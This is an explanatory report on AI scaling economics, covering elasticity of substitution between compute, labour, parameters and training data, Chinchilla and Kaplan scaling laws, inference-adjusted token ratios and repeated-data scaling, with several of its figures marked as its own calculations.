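# Whether compute, data and algorithmic effort can be treated as fixed input proportions in AI progress

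## The inputs to AI progress and what fixed proportions mean

The inputs to AI progress are the resources that developers use to make more capable AI systems. The main ones are computing power ("compute"), data, and research into better methods, a growing share of which AI systems now do themselves. Forecasters often track only the compute used to train the largest models and use it as a proxy for the rest. This works if the other inputs grow in step with compute. Economists studying workers and machines were the first to ask whether inputs have to grow together or just happen to, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

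Developers combine inputs at two stages. In a training run, they turn compute and data into a model. In research, they turn staff time, trial runs and AI labour into better training methods, which they use in later runs.

### The training run and the research behind it

A language model is a network with a large number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a training run sets. During the run the network reads text in pieces of a word or less, called tokens, and the training program corrects the parameters a little at a time so that the network predicts the next token better. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb a run takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to pass the token through the network and 4 to work out the corrections:

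$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore takes about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, a model of the economic effects of AI automation, put the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip at roughly $3\times10^{22}$ FLOP a year. So the run would occupy a thousand such chips for about eighteen hours, if they worked at full rate throughout (in practice they don't).

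This formula gives the compute a training run uses but does not predict how good the model will be. The same $6\times10^{22}$ FLOP could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally good. For a given amount of training compute, the compute-optimal ratio is the number of tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss (the model's average error in predicting text). Forecasting a model's quality from its training compute alone therefore requires an assumption about how the developer will divide that compute between parameters and tokens.

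The research stage produces better training methods. Its inputs are researchers, experimental compute (trial runs that test ideas and never become the released model) and AI labour, which itself needs compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this stage separately from training. Research inputs improve algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute and data to yield AI capabilities. The paper defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. One simple measure in the paper is the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper reports that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026,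 or about two and a half times a year.

"Algorithmic effort" and "algorithmic efficiency" are easy to run together. Effort is what goes into research: person-years and trial runs. Efficiency is what comes out, and it multiplies the value of compute in the next training run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the link between them as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

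Here $A$ is the quality of algorithms, $\dot{A}$ its rate of improvement, $K$ research compute, $L$ research labour and $\theta$ a scaling constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate or obstruct each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ captures whether proportional improvements get harder to find ($\phi < 1$) or easier ($\phi > 1$) as algorithms get better. Doubling effective research effort therefore at most doubles the speed at which efficiency improves from its current level, rather than doubling efficiency itself.

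Whether the proportions are fixed depends on $F(K, L)$, the function that turns compute $K$ and labour $L$ into effective research effort. Whitfill and Wu also allow substitution within $L$. They imagine an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, and they count labour as the number of humans plus the number of copies of that AI that the available inference compute can run. This assumes that humans and AIs are interchangeable, so any bottleneck has to come from $K$. Cunningham and colleagues more cautiously treat human labour, AI capabilities, experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs. They consider the function that combines them far from obvious, since it depends on how humans and AI systems differ.

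### Measuring how easily one input replaces another

$F$ is a production function, a formula for the most output obtainable from given quantities of inputs. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from a small extra amount of it, with the other inputs unchanged. For example, $F_L$, the marginal product of labour, is the extra output a lab gets from slightly more research labour with the same compute.

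Suppose a lab replaces some of its researchers with compute and keeps its research output the same. As compute becomes plentiful relative to researchers, a further chip helps less and a further researcher helps more, so the ratio $F_L/F_K$ rises. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, compares the change in the mix with the change in that ratio, at constant output:

$$\sigma = \frac{d\ln(K/L)}{d\ln(F_L/F_K)}$$

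At $\sigma = 2$, a 2% change in the mix shifts relative marginal products by only 1%, so a lab can change its mix a lot before the scarcer input becomes much more valuable. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the same change shifts them by 4%. Fonseca, in *The Elasticity of Substitution*, traces the measure to John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933, who developed it independently while studying labour and capital.

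Under fixed proportions $\sigma$ is 0. Economists call this the Leontief case and write it

$$F = \min(K/a,\; L/b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of compute and labour that each unit of output requires. Output follows whichever input runs short. If every experiment takes eight chips and one person to look after it, a ninth chip does nothing until there are seven more and another person.

When $\sigma$ is 1 and doubling all inputs doubles output, the production function must have the Cobb-Douglas form, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who introduced it in 1928:

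$$F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$$

One percent more labour now raises output by $(1-\gamma)$ percent, however much labour there already is. Each added researcher contributes less than the last, but output can grow without limit. When $\sigma$ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is a weighted sum, $\gamma K + (1-\gamma)L$.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function contains all of these cases:

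$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES production function to economics in 1961 (Biddle 2020, *The Origins of the CES Production Function*). The weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. As $\sigma$ falls towards 0, $\rho$ goes to minus infinity and the formula approaches the Leontief case. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, $\rho$ goes to 0 and the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the inputs become perfect substitutes. (Fonseca writes the exponent with the opposite sign, which often causes confusion when comparing texts.) Inputs are gross complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

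### What happens when only one input grows

Suppose a lab has one unit each of compute and labour, where a unit is the amount it has today, and the two have equal weights ($\gamma = 0.5$). Output is then 1. Increasing labour while compute stays at 1 roughly represents a lab that gets a great many AI researchers but no new chips for experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, labour × 10 | Output, labour × 100 | Ceiling as labour grows |
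|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

In the row for $\sigma = 0.5$, $\rho$ is $-1$, so output is $1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)$. With $K = 1$ and $L = 10$, that is $1/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 1.82. Adding labour shrinks only the 0.05 term, so output cannot exceed $1/0.5 = 2$ while compute stays fixed. Going from ten units of labour to eleven adds about 0.015 to output, compared with 0.15 under Cobb-Douglas and 0.5 under perfect substitution.

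Every $\sigma$ below 1 implies a ceiling of this kind, but its height varies enormously. With equal weights, the ceiling is about 1.2 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 512 at $\sigma = 0.9$. Tenfold labour at $\sigma = 0.9$ gives about 2.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas figure. So a finding that two inputs are gross complements does not by itself show that a bottleneck is near. Judging that requires the value of $\sigma$, the weights, and an estimate of how lopsided the input mix will become.

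Near the starting point, 1% more labour adds about 0.5% to output in every row of the table except fixed proportions, where it adds nothing. If labour and compute both rise tenfold, output rises tenfold in all five rows. This is why forecasts from a single input can do well for years. While the inputs grow together, $\sigma$ doesn't affect the forecast, so a forecaster who has the wrong value for it won't discover the error until one input grows faster than the others.

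### Three claims about a constant ratio

The statement that AI inputs come in fixed proportions can be a claim about technology, that the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is 0 and extra chips are useless without extra researchers, or extra parameters without extra data. It can also be a claim that developers could use a different mix but choose the present one because it is the cheapest, and that it will remain so as long as prices and methods don't change. Or it can be only a forecaster's working assumption, made because figures are missing or because a model with every input would be unwieldy.

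These three interpretations lead to different forecasts. If the technology allows no substitution, progress follows the scarcest input and extra money spent on the others is wasted. If the stable ratio is a choice, developers respond to a shortage of one input by changing the mix, and progress slows by less than it would if they couldn't. The size of that difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If the ratio is only a modeling convenience, it isn't evidence about what developers can or will do.

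Simplifying assumptions like this are common and usually acknowledged. *GATE* treats total investment as the only research input, so that it doesn't have to track human and AI labour separately, and it leaves out the availability and quality of data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute at the four firms they studied. They relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. They rightly call this a significant limitation. Because they assumed the ratio was constant, their data can't be cited as evidence that labs keep research and training compute in fixed proportion.

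Suppose, though, that somebody does measure the ratio properly and finds it steady. It is tempting to conclude that the technology requires it. The algebra of cost minimisation shows why this doesn't follow. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost adjusts its mix until the last dollar spent on compute and the last dollar spent on staff buy the same amount of it. At that point the ratio of marginal products equals the ratio of prices, $w/r$, where $w$ is the cost of a researcher and $r$ the cost of a unit of compute. Putting this into the CES function gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu use (with $L$ for their human labour):

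$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \sigma\ln\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If relative prices stay constant, the right-hand side does too, whatever $\sigma$ is. A lab with perfectly rigid technology and a lab with very flexible technology would both show a flat line. Their lines would differ only when relative prices change. If researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher stays the same at $\sigma = 0$, rises about 3.2-fold at 0.5, tenfold at 1, and a hundredfold at 2.

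Within a training run, as long as compute is the only expense, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token means that 1% more parameters always requires as much additional compute as 1% more tokens. A steady number of tokens per parameter could therefore mean only that the best training recipe has not changed.

In research, compute became dramatically cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, according to Whitfill and Wu's series. A flat ratio of compute to researchers over such a period would be some evidence of a low $\sigma$, but not proof, because methods change too. Economists call an improvement factor-augmenting if it has the same effect as having more of one particular input. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, while better experimental technique makes each unit of research compute do the work of ten. The price change pushes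 compute per researcher up 3.2-fold. The better technique pushes it down by the same factor, because when inputs are complements, a lab needs less raw compute per researcher once each unit does more. The ratio therefore stays flat even though $\sigma$ is not 0.

National income figures are similarly ambiguous. Cobb-Douglas production would explain why labour and capital receive roughly constant shares of income, but Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004) point out in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US* that other values of $\sigma$ also fit, given a suitable pattern of technical progress.

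Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research staff and experimental compute both triple every year, which keeps compute per researcher constant. This simplifies the calculation, because the growth rate of total research effort is an average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending, which are unknown. If both inputs triple, total effort triples whatever the shares are. But both figures are rounded. The underlying sources estimate that staff at frontier labs grows two- to threefold a year, and that AI chip capacity, used as a proxy for experimental compute, grows about 3.3-fold. If staff doubled each year, compute per researcher would rise by 65% a year and more than quadruple in three years. If staff tripled, it would rise by 10% a year. Cunningham and colleagues do not take their constant ratio to mean that AI research requires fixed proportions,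 and they describe the existing evidence on substitution between labour and experimental compute as inconclusive.

They exclude the compute that runs AI researchers from that average because they think its share of spending is probably still small. Unlike the other inputs, it may not stay in fixed proportion. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be modest. Even so, the mix of research inputs has not been constant in 2026, at least at OpenAI.

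## Model size and training data within one run

It is easier to measure substitution between model size and training data than between researchers and chips, because a lab can train several hundred small models, vary the mix on purpose and record the loss each time. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this at DeepMind with over 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and the training runs used 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One formula fits the results fairly well:

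$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, and $N$ and $D$ are again parameters and training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

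*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and obtained $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. With these values, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. More data can reduce only the data penalty, so this model's loss stays above about 1.90 however many tokens the developer adds.

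### Dividing a compute budget

A developer with training compute $C$ has to choose $N$ and $D$ so that $6ND = C$. Replacing $D$ with $C/(6N)$ leaves the loss as a function of $N$ alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The left side is proportional to the fall in loss from 1% more parameters, and the right side to the fall from 1% more tokens. Either one costs 1% more compute. If the two sides differ, the developer can lower the loss by moving compute towards the larger one. Solving for the best $N$ and $D$ gives the result that Hoffmann and colleagues report:

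$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The compute-optimal ratio is the second divided by the first:

$$\frac{D^*}{N^*} = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

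Compute drops out of this expression only if $\alpha = \beta$. If $\alpha$ is larger, the size penalty fades faster than the data penalty as runs grow, so the best ratio rises with compute. If $\beta$ is larger, it falls. (None of this is specific to language. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) uses the same derivation for models trained on text descriptions of molecules.)

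With equal exponents, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that the usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, requires $B \approx 2.85A$ when $\alpha$ is about 0.35. The optimal ratio is sensitive to these constants. If $B/A$ were 10% higher, it would be about 31% higher.

A firm's spending on workers and machines is a sum, but the compute budget of a training run is a product, $C = 6ND$, because each of the $D$ tokens has to pass through each of the $N$ parameters. One more token requires $6N$ FLOP and one more parameter requires $6D$ FLOP, so the mix of parameters and tokens determines how much compute a token requires relative to a parameter. Market prices don't affect this ratio, although cheaper chips let the developer afford a larger $C$. Researchers therefore have to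 learn from experiments how well parameters and tokens substitute for each other.

### How well tokens replace parameters

In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from $6\times10^{18}$ to $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. The loss was high for very small and very large models, with a clear minimum in between. This minimum is evidence that the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is below 1, meaning that model size $N$ and training data $D$ are gross complements. The compute budget limits the product $ND$. If $\sigma$ were exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and both inputs had the same exponent, performance would depend only on that product, so every split of the budget would be equally good. If one exponent were larger, the best split would go as far as possible towards that input. If $\sigma$ were above 1, the best split would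 also be at an extreme.

The formula also gives a value for $\sigma$. What follows is an own calculation, not a published estimate. When $\alpha = \beta$, the formula rearranges to

$$(L-E)^{-1/\alpha} = \left(AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\alpha}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The left side rises as the loss falls, so it can serve as output. The right side is a CES function with $\rho = -\alpha$, up to a constant factor. Since $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$,

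$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

which is 0.74 at $\alpha = 0.35$.

When the exponents differ, the function is no longer CES and $\sigma$ varies with the mix. Write $u = \alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ and $v = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The marginal products are then $u/N$ and $v/D$. To hold the loss constant, a small change in the mix has to satisfy $u\,d\ln N + v\,d\ln D = 0$, for example $d\ln N = v\,dt$ and $d\ln D = -u\,dt$. The mix $\ln(N/D)$ then changes by $(u+v)\,dt$, and the log of the marginal product of tokens relative to that of parameters changes by $[(1+\beta)u + (1+\alpha)v]\,dt$. Dividing the first by the second gives

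$$\sigma = \frac{u+v}{(1+\beta)u+(1+\alpha)v}$$

At the compute-optimal point $u = v$, so

$$\sigma = \frac{2}{2+\alpha+\beta}$$

The 2022 exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ of 0.76 at the optimum, and between 0.75 and 0.78 away from it. The exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted give 0.74. Since $\sigma$ is below 1 but well above 0, parameters and tokens are complements and are far from fixed proportions.

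### What a wrong ratio costs

How much does it matter if a developer gets the ratio wrong? The case with equal exponents is again the easiest. At the optimum the two penalties are then equal. If the developer multiplies tokens per parameter by $r$ while keeping compute the same, $N$ shrinks by $\sqrt{r}$ and $D$ grows by $\sqrt{r}$. One penalty grows by $r^{\alpha/2}$ and the other shrinks by the same factor. Along the optimal path, the part of the loss above $E$ falls as $C^{-\alpha/2}$. Making up for the wrong ratio therefore takes this multiple of the original compute:

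$$M(r) = \left(\frac{r^{\alpha/2}+r^{-\alpha/2}}{2}\right)^{2/\alpha}$$

The table compares the result for $\alpha = \beta = 0.35$ with the multiple that strictly fixed proportions would imply (own calculation). The values are the same for an error in either direction.

| Distance from the best ratio | Compute for the same loss, $\alpha = \beta = 0.35$ | Compute for the same loss, fixed proportions |
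|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.04 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 1.11 | 3 |
| 5-fold | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 5.4 | 100 |

A developer who misses the best ratio of training data to model size by a factor of three wastes about a tenth of the compute. The best ratio is also hard to locate, because runs with quite different ratios give almost the same loss. The last row is less reliable than the others because it assumes the formula holds at extreme ratios, where it fits worst.

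### Kaplan's exponents and Hoffmann's

For two years the standard advice was to increase model size much faster than data, rather than to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. With those exponents, tokens per parameter should fall as $C^{-0.46}$, to about an eighth for every hundredfold increase in compute. Developers built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

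Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways. They tracked the loss of models of fixed sizes during training, compared model sizes at fixed compute budgets, and fitted the loss formula to all the final losses. These methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The first method gives 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 400 million parameters and 21 for one with a trillion, so the ratio is practically constant.

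Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction on a large run. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and over four times as much data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The next table uses their parameter and token counts. The last column is this report's own calculation with the cost formula above, taking 20 tokens per parameter as the best ratio.

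| Model | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, relative to an optimal run with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 1.0 |

By this estimate, developers using the old ratio wasted roughly half of their compute. That was expensive, but under fixed proportions Gopher would have wasted about 95%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that Chinchilla and Gopher are the only comparable pair at that scale, and Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and a slightly modified tokenizer. The comparison is much better evidence that the ratio of training tokens to parameters should rise than that it should be 20.

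Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their large disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the corrections to the parameters shrink during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all models. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point, so short runs looked worse than they should have, and data looked less useful than it was.

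*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a simpler explanation in how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner trends. The table is negligible in large models, but it makes up half of a model with around 10 million other parameters, and Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The table's share shrinks as models grow, so a count that leaves it out grows faster than the full count. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range and counted parameters Kaplan's way. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and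 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the schedule made little difference.

Porian and colleagues (2024), however, traced the gap to several choices, including how long to warm up the learning rate and whether to tune the training settings separately at each scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that tuning matters most. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law with 4 combinations of settings per scale, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. All six ways they counted parameters gave reasonable laws. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, because Lourie and colleagues were testing how well each law predicts the loss. Two laws can both predict the loss well and still recommend different splits between model size and data, because the loss changes very little near the best split.

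Hoffmann's third method also had a fault. Its formula put the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues put its general recommendation at about 70. The other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions in a published chart and fitted the formula again, which brought the recommendation back to around 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. This also explains the implausibly narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. By the cost formula, a developer who followed the recommendation of 70 would have used only about 15% more compute than necessary.

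The refit's exponent for model size is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. If compute increases a hundredfold, the 80% interval for the change in tokens per parameter runs from a 28% fall to a 10% rise (own calculation). These data are consistent with either a constant ratio or a moderate decline.

### Changes in the best ratio

The exponents and constants depend on the architecture, the training recipe and the dataset, including its quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the developer DeepSeek, which found that parameters and tokens should still grow roughly in proportion but that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose documents that resemble the tasks a developer cares about. Across more than 500 models, this selection matched a strong baseline with 35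 to 55% of its compute. The best filter kept the top 3% of the text at $10^{20}$ FLOP and the top 30% at $10^{23}$. A count of tokens therefore doesn't measure the same input at every scale, because larger runs benefit from text that smaller runs should exclude.

The shape of the formula matters too. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, worked at Meta with two large grids of training runs, one of them released by another group under the name Farseer. They found that Hoffmann's formula does well in the middle of a grid and errs by several percent at the corners, where runs have far too much data for their size or far too little. In that formula, extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much data the model sees. In the measured runs they helped more when there was more data. The proposed correction adds one exponent, $k$:

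$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

This is Hoffmann's formula when $k = 1$. On the two main grids, $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45. On Hoffmann's own data, $k$ was 0.77 and the correction hardly improved the predictions.

Raising the bracket to a power doesn't change which combinations of $N$ and $D$ give the same loss, so the expressions for the best ratio and for $\sigma$ still hold, but the exponents in them change. On Meta's grid, Hoffmann's formula gives exponents of 0.34 and 0.31, and the corrected one gives 0.73 and 0.63. By the expression derived above, $\sigma$ falls from 0.75 to 0.60. A wrong ratio therefore wastes more compute. Reaching the same loss takes about 2.3 times the compute if the ratio is off by a factor of ten, and about 15 times if it is off by a factor of a hundred (own calculation, treating both exponents as 0.68). On the Farseer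 runs, $\sigma$ falls less, from 0.80 to 0.74. Meta's grid gives the strongest evidence for rigidity in these studies, but even there a tenfold error requires far less extra compute than it would under fixed proportions, where it would require ten times the compute.

Under the corrected formula, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls with compute in the Farseer runs but rises with compute on Meta's grid. Videau and colleagues confirmed the Farseer result without assuming any formula, by estimating the slopes of the loss surface directly and finding where the two inputs were equally valuable. Extrapolated to $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP on the Farseer data, Hoffmann's formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the corrected formula and the direct estimates give 20 to 40. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. They add that training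 settings can shift the inferred ratio, so part of the difference between the grids may come from tuning.

Training runs that all use the same ratio of tokens to parameters are a poor guide to runs at other ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested this by fitting scaling laws to such runs and using them to predict loss at different ratios. On average, Hoffmann's form explained 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's explained only 50%. Labs that keep to one ratio therefore produce little evidence about how models trained at other ratios would perform.

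Outside language there is even less reason to expect a constant ratio of data to parameters. Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, trained models on molecules written as text. Their scaling laws were meant to keep the models compute-optimal, and the condition for the optimum gives the relation $D \propto N^{\alpha/\beta}$ between data and model size. They treat the exponent as a clue to the quality of the data. The smaller of their two main models has 28 million parameters and saw 245 million molecules, about 9 per parameter. The larger has 1.8 billion parameters and saw 2 billion molecules, about 1 per parameter. If both runs were close to optimal, the optimal amount of data grew roughly as the square root of model size. Two models can't establish an exponent, but the larger one would have needed almost 16 billion molecules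 to match the smaller one's ratio.

Sparse architectures change what the ratio of tokens to parameters means. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters, so training takes about 6 FLOP per *active* parameter per token. A developer can add blocks without adding much compute, so the compute budget no longer ties the total number of parameters to the number of tokens. The model then has one ratio for active parameters and another for all parameters, and neither has to be near 20. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the advantage of sparse models shrank as the models grew, but they note that the study kept the number of training tokens fixed and so may have underestimated the gain from sparsity.

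All of these estimates assume a supply of fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model for less than one pass through their data, and models scale differently on repeated or synthetic text.

### Training small models for longer

The compute-optimal ratio minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that, because of hardware limits, researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than is compute-efficient. Another reason to train smaller models is that they take less memory and compute to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out of Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size. A developer who expects heavy use can train a model smaller than the compute-optimal one on more data.

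Assume that both exponents in the formula are 0.35 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. A developer could then match Chinchilla's loss with a smaller model of about 28 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter (own calculation). Training would take 1.6 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, but the model would later use only 40% as much compute per token. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the model would need only about 16 billion parameters, but training would take 5.4 times as much compute. Below about 10 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough, because the size penalty alone would exceed Chinchilla's size and data penalties combined. This limit reflects the complementarity between model size and data, but under fixed proportions the developer couldn't shrink the model at all without increasing the loss.

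Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, against 6 in training. A model that handles $T$ tokens over its lifetime therefore costs $6ND + 2NT$ FLOP in total. This is no longer a simple product of $N$ and $D$. Adding 1% to the parameters still raises the whole bill by 1%, but adding 1% to the training tokens raises only the training part. With equal exponents, the cheapest way to reach a given loss has the ratio

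$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(1+\frac{T}{3D}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the model handles as many tokens in use as it saw in training, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rises from 20 to about 45. If it handles three times as many, serving takes as much compute as training and the best ratio is about 145. These figures assume that a FLOP costs the same in both uses. Chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training, which would push the best ratio higher.

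Prices and expected demand affect the mix of parameters and training data through the cost of serving the model. Two labs with the same technology and training compute can choose ratios of tokens to parameters that differ several-fold because one expects more users. A rising ratio in released models therefore needn't mean that the exponents have changed, but it does mean that training compute overstates quality. On the figures above, a model trained at 200 tokens per parameter only matches the loss of a compute-optimal run that uses about 64% as much compute.

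## Using compute to make up for scarce data

The formulas for dividing training compute between parameters and tokens assume an unlimited supply of fresh tokens. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year. The compute used for pre-training, the main training run on general text, grows fourfold a year. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, four times the compute requires twice as many tokens. A developer who runs out of new text can still use compute to train on the old text again, train a larger model or several models, train on text written by a model, or have a model practise tasks with checkable answers.

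### Repeating the same text

Suppose a developer has $U$ unique tokens and trains for $R$ passes over them (usually called epochs), so that the run processes $D = RU$ tokens. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues published an influential scaling law for this case in 2023. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, restate it. The law keeps Hoffmann's formula but replaces $D$ with a smaller quantity of effective data:

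$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + s\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/s}\right)\right]$$

The first repeat is worth almost as much as fresh text, but later ones are worth less and less. Effective data stays below $(1+s)U$ however long the run. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law to the 2023 runs, which went up to 64 passes, and got an $s$ of about 24. With that value, four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.8 times as much fresh text, and 64 passes are worth as much as one pass over 23 times as much (own calculation). The usual summary, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) repeats, is that up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text.

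In this law another pass can be nearly useless but never harmful. In practice models overfit: they keep improving on the training text and get worse on text they have not seen. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count every repeated token as a full token and add a separate penalty for the repetition:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Among the runs with more than one pass, the 2023 discount explained 58% of the variation in loss and the new law explained 95%. A version with four fitted constants in the penalty explained 99%. In that version, the penalty grows as the number of extra passes to the power 1.7, so each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. With 200 million unique tokens, it predicts the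 lowest loss at about 8 passes for a model with 250 million parameters and about 5 for one with 500 million (own calculation).

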